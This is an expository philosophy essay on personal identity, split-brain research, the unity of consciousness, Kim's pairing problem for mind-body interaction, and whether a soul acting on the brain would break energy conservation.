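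In 1785, Thomas Reid wrote that he was something that thinks, acts and suffers, rather than the thoughts, actions and feelings themselves. He also objected to John Locke's explanation of personal identity by memory. Reid imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to be a brave officer, and ends as a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers what the officer did but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. The case refutes a simple memory theory but is less damaging to a bundle theory. Parfit, for example, requires only a chain of overlapping links, and such a chain connects the general to the boy.

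John Foster, a twentieth-century dualist, accepted Hume's report but disputed what follows from it. He argued that even if we never detect ourselves apart from our experiences, we do detect ourselves in them. When we notice a pain, we notice ourselves hurting, not a separate object called "pain". Many people will agree, but others will suspect that Foster mistook a feature of grammar for something he found by introspection. It is hard to see how further introspection could settle the matter.

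A less introspective objection is that if a mind is a bundle of experiences, each experience ought to be able to exist separately, as the bricks of a house can. Hume accepted this, but most philosophers think it absurd that a mind could consist of one red after-image, particularly one that had separated from somebody else's mind. E. J. Lowe added that we cannot say which headache we mean without saying whose it is, so experiences depend on persons for their identity. A bundle theorist can accept this dependence but deny that a person is anything beyond the bundle. Similarly, a chess move cannot exist outside a game, and we identify it by saying which game it belongs to, yet the game is nothing over and above the moves and the relations between them.

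### Would it have been me?

In 1981, Geoffrey Madell tried to get past this clash of intuitions by asking what might have been, instead of asking about survival through time. A wooden table could not have been made of ice, since that would have been another table, but it could presumably have contained 5 percent different wood. With, say, 25 percent different wood, there is no clear answer to whether it would have been *this* table, and once we know how much wood the two tables share, there is nothing left to find out.

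Now take a man called Jones, and suppose that the sperm from which he came had differed by a few molecules. If we increase the difference gradually, we reach a point at which it is not a matter of fact whether the resulting body would have been Jones's body. But Jones may ask, "Would *I* have existed?" He could answer in three ways:

1. Either he would have existed or he wouldn't, though he cannot tell which.
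2. There is no fact of the matter.
3. He would have existed to some degree.

The third answer is hard to understand. If the other person's life would have been exactly like Jones's, and Jones would have existed "85 percent", it is unclear which 85 percent of the experiences would have been his. The second answer also seems wrong when we consider twins. Suppose Jones learns that the embryo he came from had divided, and that the other half soon died. He thinks that if his own half had died instead, he would never have existed, though someone very like him would have. He seems to be right, and not merely choosing a way of speaking. If there is a fact in that case, it is difficult to say at what point there would stop being one as we move to the altered sperm. That leaves the first answer, on which Jones's existence is always all or nothing. But anything with parts can partly overlap with something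 else, so Jones has no parts. His body has very many, so he is not his body.

The twin case is weaker evidence than it first appears. A physicalist can agree that it has a definite answer, since the half that died was a separate clump of cells. But a series of cases can have definite answers at each end and none in the middle. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, yet it doesn't follow that baldness begins at an exact number of hairs. Madell's argument therefore depends on the conviction that one's own existence, unlike baldness, can't have borderline cases.

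Parfit replies by challenging the conviction that survival must be all or nothing. He imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of his cells and change his memories and character. The smallest operation leaves him much as he was, while the largest produces a person who resembles Greta Garbo and has nothing of Parfit left. If survival is all or nothing, then somewhere in the range a few cells make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever discover which ones. Parfit found it more plausible that "Will it be me?" is an empty question in the middle cases, because anyone who knows how much of the brain and the psychology will carry over already knows everything there is to know. The same reply applies to Jones and the altered sperm. Parfit admitted that he found his own view hard to believe, though he thought the arguments for it were good.

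Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, describes some odd consequences of this view. Meteorologists can decide whether a storm becomes a hurricane at 73 or 74 miles an hour. If persons are like storms, a community could decide that a person begins at conception, or at the first breath. But a decision about words cannot create a conscious being. So there must already be several physical objects, with slightly different beginnings, any of which "I" might have referred to, and each seems to have whatever consciousness requires. Roderick Chisholm and Richard Swinburne took our discomfort with such results as evidence that a person is not an ordinary physical object. Zimmerman thinks it supports at most the conclusion that we do not know what kind of thing we are. This seems fair, and even if Madell is right, a person need not be an immaterial soul. Chisholm took seriously the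 idea that a person might be a tiny physical particle somewhere in the brain, though that is about as hard to believe as dualism.

### From nonphysical properties to nonphysical things

Ralph Weir tries to reach nonphysical substances from premises that property dualists already accept. He uses "substance" in the first sense, for something that can exist by itself. Put simply, the argument is:

1. The reasoning behind the zombie argument is that a physical world without experience is conceivable, and that what is conceivable in the right way is possible.
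2. Experience without a physical world is conceivable too, as when Descartes supposes that his body and everything around him are illusions.
3. So, by the same reasoning, experience could exist without anything physical.
4. A mere property of a brain could not exist without the brain.
5. So anyone who accepts the zombie argument should accept that there are nonphysical substances.

Weir gives a version of Descartes's argument that avoids the word "I". Physicalists often say that "I" refers to whoever is speaking without revealing what sort of thing the speaker is. If they are right, Descartes's own version is unreliable.

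A property dualist could resist the second step. Perhaps a mind stays the same mind through time only because of its relation to one body, in which case a disembodied mind may not be conceivable. Zimmerman also points out that many people can conceive of being wholly physical as easily as being disembodied, which leads to the same kind of stand-off as Frankish's anti-zombies. But a property dualist who uses this objection against Weir will have trouble explaining why it doesn't also undermine the zombie argument, so Weir's argument is quite strong against property dualists.

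Even if consciousness could exist by itself, it might be only a stream of experiences with no lasting subject. Hume thought that each perception could exist without anything else to support it, and remarked that if a substance is anything that can exist by itself, perceptions are themselves substances.

### The unity of consciousness

Suppose a woman sees a book fall, hears it land and feels a pain in her toe. She can tell at once that the thing that saw the fall also heard the thud and felt the pain. Three separate thinkers who each had one of these experiences could not tell this, and tying them together would not help. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano said that expecting this to help would be like hoping that a blind man and a deaf man could jointly compare colours with sounds, just because one hears and the other sees.

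William Hasker, a contemporary dualist, turns this into an argument against physicalism. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person experiences a whole visual field at once, as a unity.
2. Only something that functions as a whole, and not merely as a system of parts, could do this.
3. A brain functions only as a system of parts.
4. So the subject of experience is not a brain.

Physicalists can question the second premise. The activity of many parts might constitute one experience, as the activity of many musicians constitutes one performance, though Hasker would say that a performance is one thing only to someone who hears it. Physicalists can also question the third premise, if some states of the brain belong to large regions as wholes. Brentano saw that unity does not prove the subject has no parts. An extended thing might have each of its experiences as a whole, with the experience spread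 equally over all of it. According to Zimmerman, no argument against this possibility has won wide acceptance, even among dualists.

Positing a soul does not by itself explain why experience is unified. If the soul is made of some immaterial stuff, why that stuff has unified experience is as puzzling as why a brain does. Descartes avoided this problem by holding that the soul's whole nature is to be conscious, but he then had to say that we are conscious even in dreamless sleep. Swinburne instead allows that a person can stop existing for a while and then start again. Hasker thinks that a sufficiently complex nervous system generates a new, nonphysical subject, somewhat as a magnet generates a field, and that this subject continues to depend on the brain.

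### Patients with a divided brain

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres of the brain. If the unity of consciousness depends on the brain, this operation might damage that unity. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues began testing patients who had had the operation in the early 1960s. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere speaks. The researchers could therefore show something to one hemisphere and ask the other about it.

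Patients easily named a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, yet the left hand could pick out the matching object. One patient, Joe, saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why. In another experiment, he guessed aloud a digit shown only to his right hemisphere, while his left hand pointed up or down to correct him. It is natural to describe this as two people playing a game.

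Outside the laboratory, however, these patients behave normally and say that they feel unchanged. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) also reviews exceptions inside the laboratory. Patients can judge whether two tilted lines would meet if extended, even when each hemisphere sees only one line. They see apparent motion between a dot on one side of the visual field and a dot on the other. Every patient tested for this can report that something appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field.

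*Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenges the view that split-brain surgery divides consciousness, using five experiments with two patients. As is usual after the surgery, the patients could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they recognised the location, orientation and identity of stimuli well above chance in both halves of the visual field, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. This held even when they were confident in their answers, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious perception. They concluded that the surgery splits perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

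In reply, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Unifying control over the body* that the key patient could report where a stimulus was through the "wrong" hemisphere, but not what it was. Location is the kind of information one hemisphere could signal to the other through small movements of the eyes or face. This is called cross-cueing, and these patients had had years to perfect it. An earlier patient, LB, could name any digit from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but he took longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until a number "stood out". Each hemisphere can also control simple movements of the hand on its own side, and connections deeper in the brain survive the operation.

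Volz and colleagues think that the hemispheres have separate streams of consciousness. In one experiment they cite, patients found a visual target about twice as fast when the display was spread across both halves of the visual field instead of one, while healthy people were no faster. This shows that the hemispheres can search independently, but not that there are two conscious subjects. A healthy brain also runs many processes in parallel, and we don't conclude from this that it contains several people.

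*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), the newest patient study, tested four patients. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum, and one, BT, kept about a centimetre at the back. They did five bedside tasks: counting fingers, locating touches, naming objects by feel, copying patterns with blocks and making gestures on command. In the touch task, a blindfolded patient felt a touch on a finger and had to point to the same spot on either the same hand or the other.

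| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Cut completely | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | Cut completely | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| TJ | Cut completely | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ insisted that she felt nothing when an experimenter put an object in her left hand, though she had located every touch on that hand when she could answer with it. BT showed no disconnection on any of the five tasks. There were few trials, and experimenters stopped some tasks early to spare patients frustration, but the contrast between the two patients is striking. Bekir and colleagues see no sign of the unified control that Pinto's group reported. However, their patients had less time to adapt than Pinto's, so some of the difference may be due to practice.

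*Visual integration across fixation* (2023), a follow-up from Pinto's group, found in two experiments with one patient that automatic integration across the two sides of the visual field fails while deliberate integration remains possible. At a symposium in March 2026, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Edward de Haan again argued against two conscious agents. Michael Miller, who worked on the study of BT, reported that some of the German patients had done a computerised version of Pinto's 2017 task with eye tracking and showed no unified control. In 2020, de Haan and colleagues, a group drawn from both sides of the dispute, had agreed that the evidence was insufficient to decide the question, and it probably still is.

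### One subject, two, or something between

If a complete operation does leave two subjects, a surgeon has turned one subject into two by cutting tissue, which is hard to reconcile with a subject that has no parts. A defender of simple souls can say that the soul stays with the left hemisphere while the right works without experience, or that a new soul joins the right. The experiments don't rule out either suggestion, but the theory gives no reason to expect either. Hasker can explain the division more easily, but only if the mind is divisible. On his view the mind depends on the brain for its existence, so it might divide when the brain does, as breaking a magnet leaves two magnets, each with its own field.

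If only one subject remains, this gives little support to souls, since the deeper connections between the hemispheres might keep it one. BT's case suggests that a small part of the corpus callosum can be enough. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The neuroscientist Christof Koch argues from this theory that at some point in the operation, cutting a few more fibres must turn one mind into two. BT's case fits this prediction, but one patient cannot show whether the change is sudden or gradual.

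A third possibility is that the hemispheres share some experiences, such as the awareness that something flashed on the left, but not others, such as awareness of its shape. Thomas Nagel suggested that the number of subjects might then not be a whole number. A bundle theorist can accept this fairly easily, because co-consciousness could link some of a patient's experiences and not others. It is a much greater problem for Madell, who holds that any experience either is mine or is not.

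Parfit drew a further argument from these cases, which requires only that one person *could* have two streams of consciousness. He imagines that he can divide his mind at will, and does so near the end of a physics exam to try two methods on the last problem. Each hand writes out one calculation, and neither stream is aware of the other until he reunites them. If he has both streams, belonging to him cannot be what unites the experiences within one stream, because the experiences in the other stream belong to him too. Some relation between the experiences themselves must unite them. Someone who believes in subjects can reply that there are two subjects during the division, one for each stream. But then neither subject would be simply identical with Parfit, who is one person before and after the division.

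## How could a nonphysical mind act on one particular brain?

Most dualists think that minds affect bodies, whether a mind is a lasting subject or only a stream of experiences. For example, a man decides to stand up, and his legs straighten. If the decision is not physical, something nonphysical has affected his nerves and muscles. Since Descartes's lifetime, philosophers have asked how that could happen.

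### Elisabeth's question

In his 1641 objections to the *Meditations*, the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi asked how a mind that takes up no space could join with even a minute part of the brain, since the smallest part still has some size. *The 'Scandal' of Cartesian Interactionism* calls this the problem of heterogeneity, because soul and body are so unlike each other.

Elisabeth of Bohemia made the objection more precise in a May 1643 letter to Descartes, translated in *Correspondence between Descartes and Princess Elisabeth* (2009). She wrote that how a thing moves seems to depend on how much something pushes it, on the manner of the push, or on the surface and shape of the pusher. Pushing requires contact, and shape requires extension. Descartes's soul has no extension, so it seems unable to move anything. Elisabeth accepted the same mechanistic physics as Descartes, as Janssen-Lauret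 notes in *Elisabeth of Bohemia as a Naturalistic Dualist*, so she was asking whether his account of the soul was consistent with his account of matter.

Descartes replied that we have separate basic notions for bodies (extension), for the soul (thought) and for the two together (their union), and that we go wrong when we use one of them to explain what belongs to another. We make this mistake when we imagine the soul moving the body as one body pushes another. He compared the soul's action to that of weight. Many people then thought of a rock's weight as a real thing, distinct from the rock, that carries it towards the centre of the earth. They had no trouble conceiving how it did this, though they did not suppose that it pressed on the rock like a hand. Descartes thought this theory of weight was false, but he believed people found it easy because they were borrowing a notion from their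 own experience of the soul moving the body.

Elisabeth did not see why a mistaken idea about rocks, which Descartes had promised to refute in his physics, should convince anyone that an immaterial thing can push a body. She wrote that she would find it easier to grant matter and extension to the soul than to accept this. She also found it hard to understand how some vapour in the body could take away the soul's power to reason well if the soul has nothing in common with the body.

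Descartes answered that people know the union of soul and body through the senses and ordinary life, not through philosophy, to which he said he gave only a few hours a year. He also conceded that nobody can conceive very clearly of soul and body as both distinct and united at the same time, since that would mean conceiving of them both as two things and as one. Elisabeth replied that her senses showed her that the soul moves the body but not how. She suggested that the soul might have unknown properties, perhaps including extension. No answer from Descartes survives.

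Her premise about contact was reasonable in 1643, but it was later abandoned. In Newton's physics the earth pulls on the moon without touching it, and physicists came to accept this although nobody could explain how. The more general worry that mind and body are too unlike to interact remains, because the earth and the moon are at least both in space.

### Must a cause resemble its effect?

Descartes thought this worry rested on an assumption nobody could prove, that two substances with different natures cannot act on each other. Hume later gave a reason to reject the assumption, though he did not believe in Cartesian souls. He argued that we never perceive a power in a cause that makes its effect happen. We find only that events of one kind regularly follow events of another, and before we look, anything might turn out to cause anything. Hume used this to argue that matter in motion could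 cause thought, but the same reasoning equally allows that thought could move matter. If people's arms regularly go up after they decide to raise them, we have the same kind of reason to say the decision causes the movement as to say fire causes smoke.

Someone may still ask by what mechanism the mind acts on the brain. McKay, in *Problems with the "Problems" with Psychophysical Causation*, replies with the example of a baseball that breaks a window. The mechanism is the series of events between the throw and the breaking, such as the ball's flight and its contact with the glass. If that series is finite, some events in it must cause the next one directly, with nothing in between. If it is infinite, nobody could finish describing the mechanism. A dualist can therefore say that the last mental event in a chain directly causes the first physical event. This seems right, but physicists can state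 exact laws for their direct links, including how strongly one thing affects another and at what distance, and interactionists have nothing comparable.

After Descartes, Nicolas Malebranche and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz denied that mind and body act on each other. Malebranche held that God is the only true cause, a view called occasionalism. When a woman wills to raise her arm, God raises it on that occasion, and when a pin pricks her, God gives her the pain. Leibniz objected that this required a perpetual miracle. In his own form of parallelism, the pre-established harmony, God had to act only once, at the creation, to make mind and body correspond from then on. Both theories depend on God, so they offer little to someone who does not already believe in him.

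### Two guns and two souls

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, a critic of substance dualism, thought the complaint that mind and body are too unlike to interact was only a vague dissatisfaction. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he replaced it with a more exact argument, now called the pairing problem, and credited its central idea to the dualist John Foster.

Suppose guns A and B go off at the same moment, and Adam and Bob die at the same moment, Adam killed by gun A and Bob by gun B. Regularity can't explain why the guns and deaths pair up this way, since a death followed the firing of each gun however we match them. The pairing holds because gun A was pointing at Adam from a certain distance, and gun B was not. We rely on the same principle when we accept an alibi, since a suspect who was in another city was not in the right spatial relation to the victim. Hume's definition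 of a cause in the *Treatise* also requires that it be next to its effect.

Now suppose that two souls are exactly alike and in exactly the same state, each willing an arm to rise, and that two exactly similar bodies each raise an arm. Which soul raised which arm? If souls are not in space, neither is nearer to one body than to the other. The argument runs:

1. If one soul can move a certain body and another soul cannot, this must be because the souls differ in themselves or because they stand in different relations to that body.
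2. Two souls could be exactly alike in themselves and yet move different bodies, even if the bodies were exactly alike too.
3. So what a soul is like in itself does not settle which body it can move, and some relation must do so.
4. Only a spatial relation, or a relation with a similar structure, could single out one of two exactly similar bodies.
5. Souls are not in space, and there is no other relation of this kind between souls and bodies.
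6. So souls cannot move bodies.

Saying that each soul moves its own body is circular if, as Biola University's *Why Does My Soul Act on My Particular Body* points out, a body belongs to a soul only because that soul can act on it. Saying that each soul is thinking of a particular arm doesn't help either. Two souls can both think "let my arm rise", and which arm each one means depends on the connection between soul and body that needs explaining.

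Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, doubts that anyone could show that premise 1 holds in every possible world. He prefers the weaker claim that a theory is less plausible the more unexplained differences in causal power it contains. Interactionists need many such differences, because there are billions of human minds and perhaps trillions of animal ones, each able to influence only one brain. This version of the argument shows that interactionists need strong reasons for believing in interaction, not that interaction is impossible. It also depends less on the story about identical souls. Real minds do differ, but a difference such as one person's liking for coffee does not seem able to direct a mind to a particular brain.

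### What could tie a soul to its body?

One answer, which Elisabeth suggested, is that souls are in space. Davidson (2019), in *Putting the Ghost Back in the Machine*, finds this view in Augustine, who thought that the whole soul is present in every part of the body, and in Newton, who held that nothing can exist without some relation to space. Newton's ally Samuel Clarke put the soul in the brain because he thought that a thing can act only where it is. The English philosopher Henry More held that matter can be divided and keeps other matter out, while a soul cannot be divided and can occupy the same place as a body.

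It is less clear where exactly the soul would be. The place where a person feels a sensation doesn't seem to show this. Someone with a sore hand might conclude that the soul extends into the hand, but an amputee with phantom pain might then conclude that it extends beyond the body. Davidson notes that if the pain really were in the empty space, someone else who put a hand there ought to feel it. A violin can also sound as if it is fifty metres away, but nobody thinks that the listener's soul extends to the stage.

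Kim objected that it begs the question to locate the soul in the brain merely because its effects occur there. He also argued that if several souls could occupy the same place, location would not distinguish them, and that if they could not, souls would start to look like matter. These objections make spatial souls less attractive but do not refute them. Astronomers have often located an unseen planet by its effects on other planets. The dualist might also add a law that two souls never occupy the same place, without making souls material in any other way.

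Dualists who hold that souls are not in space can appeal, as Descartes did, to a special relation of union between a soul and its body. Kim objected that the word "merely gives a name to the mystery". McKay replies that union may be a basic relation that cannot be analysed in terms of others, and that spatial relations are ultimately basic too. The comparison is not quite fair, because we can measure the distance between a gun and a man whether or not anyone fires, but we learn which soul has which body only from how they affect each other. Still, scientists often posit things they know only through their effects, and Shiller grants that a union could solve Kim's problem.

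A bolder reply is that causes and effects need no further relation to pair them. Andrew Bailey, Joshua Rasmussen and Luke Van Horn reject the claims that causation requires a spatial relation and that souls cannot be in space. If causation did require a spatial relation, a God outside space could not have created anything, so anyone who thinks such a God is possible has a reason to doubt the requirement. Paul Audi argues in *Primitive causal relations and the pairing problem* (2011) that spatial relations help us match causes with effects, but that one thing might cause another without any deeper fact to make it so.

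Chance events give some support to this. Suppose that, by a law of nature, heating a sphere of a certain metal produces a single flash at a random point within a metre of it. Two such spheres are heated side by side, and two flashes appear, each within a metre of both spheres. Neither the spheres' properties nor their positions settle which sphere produced which flash, yet each flash seems to have had its own cause. Bradford Saad, who has written several papers on the problem, accepts that such examples defeat the argument as Kim stated it. According to Saad's summary of a 2018 paper, however, two revised versions of the argument avoid them. Shiller's version also avoids them, because it concerns what a thing is able to do. The two spheres have the same ability and differ only in outcome, whereas souls would differ in what they are able to do throughout a lifetime.

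Each soul stays paired with the same body, and this is the best argument against treating the pairing as a brute fact. If nothing explains why a soul moves one particular body, nothing explains why it does not move a different one the next day. Shiller argues that this constancy is strong evidence that something keeps each mind paired with its own body.

A shared history might pair a soul with one particular brain. If a brain generates its own soul, as William Hasker believes, there could be a law that a soul acts on whatever produced it. Shiller replies that facts about a thing's past are not known to play any role in causation by themselves. But quantum mechanics may provide an example. Two particles that have interacted can remain correlated however far apart they move, and their shared past, not their distance, determines which particles are partners. Shared history seems the most promising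 answer to Kim because it needs only one law and does not require souls to have a location.

Saad (2017), in *Interactionism, haecceities, and the pairing argument*, argues that Kim's argument fails whether or not haecceities exist. A haecceity is the supposed property of being one particular thing, such as being Socrates. If haecceities exist, two souls that are otherwise exactly alike still differ, because each has its own, and that difference might explain why they move different bodies. If they don't exist, it is not obvious that two exactly similar souls could exist outside space, because nothing would make them two rather than one. Saad's argument does not explain what ties a soul to a body.

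Physicalists may have a version of the same problem. Brenner (2024), in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, argues that if people are composite physical objects, something must match each person with the particular parts that compose them, and that this matching would be just as brute as the pairing of a mind with a brain. Physicalists could reply that the arrangement of the particles determines which ones compose a person, but this is harder to defend than it sounds because many slightly different collections of particles in and around a human body are arranged almost equally well.

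### Which neurons?

Even a soul securely tied to one brain would have to act on the right part of it. Shiller calls this the neural discernment problem. A neuron either fires or does not, and its contribution to behaviour depends mainly on its connections. The motor cortex neurons that control the feet are not systematically different in themselves from those that control the hands. So a mind that wants to move a hand would have to excite some cells and leave alone billions of very similar ones.

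Shiller considers someone picking up a cup of tea. The person does not consciously choose how hard to contract each arm muscle, when to tighten the fingers or how to tilt the cup so that nothing spills. If there is a nonphysical mind, it presumably leaves such details to the brain. But the brain cannot work them out without information about what the person is trying to do. The mind must therefore produce in the brain's neurons at least a representation of the cup raised and supported.

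This cannot be a simple signal, because the person can also decide to stick out a finger or spill a little tea on purpose. A few dozen neurons could not represent all of these possibilities. Neuroscientists generally think the brain represents plans by patterns of activity across large populations of cells, which need not lie close together. The mind would have to excite one such population to lift the cup and a different one a moment later to put it down. In the 1670s, Malebranche similarly observed that people who have never heard of nerves move their arms as well as anatomists do, and he took this as a sign that they do not really move them.

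Physicalists hold that a decision to lift a cup is itself activity in certain neurons, which affect the right muscles because growth and learning have connected them to those muscles. Property dualists who think that experiences affect the brain cannot give quite the same explanation. If pain is a nonphysical property of a particular brain, it is clear which brain the pain belongs to, but these dualists still have to explain why it influences some of that brain's neurons and not others.

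The replies to Kim are less successful at explaining how a soul could act on particular neurons. A soul that occupied the whole brain would be in the same place as the neurons it should not affect. To touch only the right ones, it would need an extremely contorted shape that changed from moment to moment and differed between people, since no two brains have quite the same wiring. If the soul were instead linked to the brain by a union, there would have to be thousands of separate unions or one extremely complicated one. Something would also have to set up these unions as the brain developed, when its neurons were no easier to tell apart.

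The appeal to history is weaker too. A brain might create a soul suited to it, but that alone would not obviously match the soul's many possible states with many thousands of groups of neurons. If these links are brute facts, nothing explains why a decision to raise an arm raises it instead of making a foot stamp. Shiller allows that God could choose the neurons, and does not object to this view for people who already hold the right religious beliefs. But in that case God would decide how every human intention turns into behaviour, which is close to occasionalism.

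Interactionists can reply that the extra laws dualists posit to link brains to experiences must already distinguish one pattern of neural activity from another, even though individual neurons are much alike. If laws can do this when brains affect experiences, it is unclear why they could not do it when experiences affect brains.

Saad has described two ways this might work. In one, an experience causes whatever effects its underlying brain state causes, so that brain state determines which neurons the experience affects. This is compatible with causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a complete physical cause, but it gives our movements two causes where one would have been enough. In the other, a law makes experiences cause whatever neural activity produces a rational response to them. This avoids the duplication, but the laws of physics do not involve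 reasons, and a basic law that did would be unlike anything else in science. These proposals show that the problem can be solved, but they do not make the extra laws likely.

### Does epiphenomenalism avoid the problem?

Epiphenomenalists think that experiences have no physical effects, but they still have to answer the objection that physical and nonphysical things are too different to act on each other. If that objection is right, stubbing a toe cannot cause a nonphysical pain. *Arguments against dualism* therefore treats the objection as equally good against epiphenomenalism and interactionism.

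The pairing problem affects only some epiphenomenalists. If brains act on immaterial souls, explaining why a brain causes pain in one soul rather than another is as hard as explaining why a soul moves one body rather than another. But most modern epiphenomenalists think of experiences as properties or products of the brain. On this view, an experience exists only once a brain has produced it, so the brain does not have to be matched with an experience that already exists. For the same reason, nothing nonphysical has to pick out neurons. Epiphenomenalists do need laws connecting patterns of brain activity with experiences, and these may be complicated, but interactionists need them too.

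This result is awkward for interactionists, many of whom hold their view to avoid saying that how a pain feels makes no difference to what people do. If a soul acts through its shape, any other feeling that went with the same shape would have moved the same muscles. Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that the feeling of pain can explain behaviour by itself, since it is hard to conceive of someone who knew that feeling and, with no other motive, tried to get more of it. Shiller finds this idea very attractive, but a pain can make someone pull a hand off a stove only by affecting particular neurons, and how it hurts has no obvious bearing on which neurons it affects.

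## Would a mind that moves the brain break the conservation of energy?

Even if something tied each mind to the right neurons, moving those neurons would seem to take energy, and physicists hold that energy never comes from nothing. Many philosophers therefore think basic physics refutes interactionism. The argument goes back to Leibniz, who was using it by the 1690s.

Descartes taught that the world's total quantity of motion, meaning each body's size multiplied by its speed, never changes. Speed has no direction, so a soul could turn a moving particle without changing the total. Leibniz thought Descartes had made room for the soul in this way, though Descartes apparently never said so. Leibniz pointed out that collisions conserve momentum, which is mass times velocity and does have a direction, so a soul that turned a particle would change the total momentum. He also argued that mass times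 the square of speed, a precursor of the concept of energy, stays constant. According to *Conservation of Energy* (Pitts, 2020), he concluded that a soul could not act on a body "without a complete derangement of the laws of Nature".

The evidence for energy conservation became strong only in the 1840s, when James Joule and others measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. By the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz was turning the principle against the idea that minds move bodies. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that the conflict with physics is "widely regarded as the inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, find that philosophers rarely state the argument properly, and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

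1. If nonphysical minds influenced brains, energy conservation would fail in brains.
2. Energy conservation holds in brains, as a matter of physical law.
3. So nonphysical minds do not influence brains.

The argument applies to property dualists too, if they think that experiences affect the brain. Epiphenomenalists and parallelists have nothing to fear from it.

### Conservation in one place

In modern physics, conservation of energy means that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that crosses the region's boundary. A brain's energy changes all the time without violating conservation, because blood brings in glucose and oxygen and carries away heat. Cucu and Pitts compare energy to the people in a room where nobody is born or dies, so the number changes only when someone walks through a door.

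Physicists write this as the continuity equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∂Jx/∂x + ∂Jy/∂y + ∂Jz/∂z = 0

Here ρ is the energy per unit volume at a point, and Jx, Jy and Jz are the flows of energy in the three directions of space. The first term is the rate at which energy builds up at the point, and the other three together are the net rate at which energy flows out. Since the four terms add up to zero, energy can build up somewhere only if more flows in than out.

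The equation for conservation of energy applies separately to every point at every moment, so it could fail briefly in one person's brain and hold everywhere else. The philosopher Mario Bunge warned that if minds moved matter, "physics, chemistry, biology, and economics would collapse", but a small failure inside brains would make no difference to physical systems elsewhere.

### Why energy conservation holds

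In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether published a theorem that explains where conservation laws come from. It covers theories that follow from the principle of least action, as the basic theories of classical physics do. In such a theory, energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places.

Energy is conserved only if the laws of physics do not change with time. For example, lifting a one-kilogram weight by a metre takes 9.8 joules, because gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second per second. If gravity then strengthened to 10, lowering the weight would give back 10 joules, 0.2 more than it took to lift it.

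The algebra is short. A weight of mass m at height z, moving upwards at speed v, has energy E = ½mv² + mgz, where g is the strength of gravity. If g can change, the energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = mv(dv/dt) + mgv + mz(dg/dt)

A freely moving weight accelerates downwards at g, so dv/dt = −g and the first two terms cancel. This leaves dE/dt = mz(dg/dt), which is zero as long as gravity stays the same.

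Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, uses the changing g as a toy model of a soul. This g alters how matter moves, but it is an outside influence with no energy of its own. A soul that moves an arm acts in only one brain, during one lifetime, so the physical equations for that brain would vary with time and place.

Noether also proved the converse, that the laws do not vary with time wherever energy conservation holds. So if a soul acts at some times and not at others, energy conservation fails where it acts. The first premise of the argument, which some dualists deny, is therefore true.

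### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

For the same reason, the second premise is hard to establish without begging the question. Saying that energy conservation holds exactly in living brains amounts to saying that nothing outside physics acts on them at some times and not others, which is what the interactionist denies. Pitts concludes that the argument comes close to the complaint that if souls acted on bodies, then souls would act on bodies. An interactionist can reply that energy conservation holds wherever no mind is acting and fails slightly where one is. Cucu and Pitts call this the conditionality response and think it is the dualist's best reply, leaving quantum mechanics aside.

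Some good physicists seem to have held this view. Newton believed that the will moves the body, though it is hard to see how a body could push back on a will, as his third law would require. Leonhard Euler, who devised the mathematics of local conservation in the eighteenth century, was a committed interactionist.

A physicalist may answer that energy conservation has passed every test, and that we normally expect laws to hold in places we have not checked. We believe they hold on Venus, for example, without needing a special experiment there. Cucu and Pitts agree that it would be unreasonable to make an exception for brains without a reason, but they think the arguments for interactionism supply one. Whether they do depends on the argument. The zombie argument and Mary's story do not help much, because an epiphenomenalist can accept both. An interactionist needs a reason to think that experiences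 have physical effects, such as the apparent fact that people raise their arms because they decide to. The success of energy conservation elsewhere is some evidence against interactionism, but physics alone falls well short of refuting it.

### Attempts to keep energy constant

Many dualists have instead tried to show that minds can act without violating conservation. C. D. Broad suggested that the mind changes only how energy is distributed in the brain, not the total. This would satisfy a law about totals, but the continuity equation applies at every point. If the mind takes energy from one neuron and puts it in another without the energy passing through the space between them, the equation fails at both neurons. If the energy does travel between them, something must have set it moving, and an influence that comes and goes with a person's decisions still makes the laws vary with time. Moving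 energy around also generally changes momentum, which must be conserved too.

E. J. Lowe proposed that the mind might slightly alter physical constants inside the brain, such as the charge of the electron, without exerting any force. The example of the weight shows why this fails. A "constant" that changes with time creates or destroys energy, and Cucu and Pitts work through the equations of a simple field to show that momentum conservation fails as well. (Another suggestion, known as double prevention, is that the mind removes something that would have blocked a movement.)

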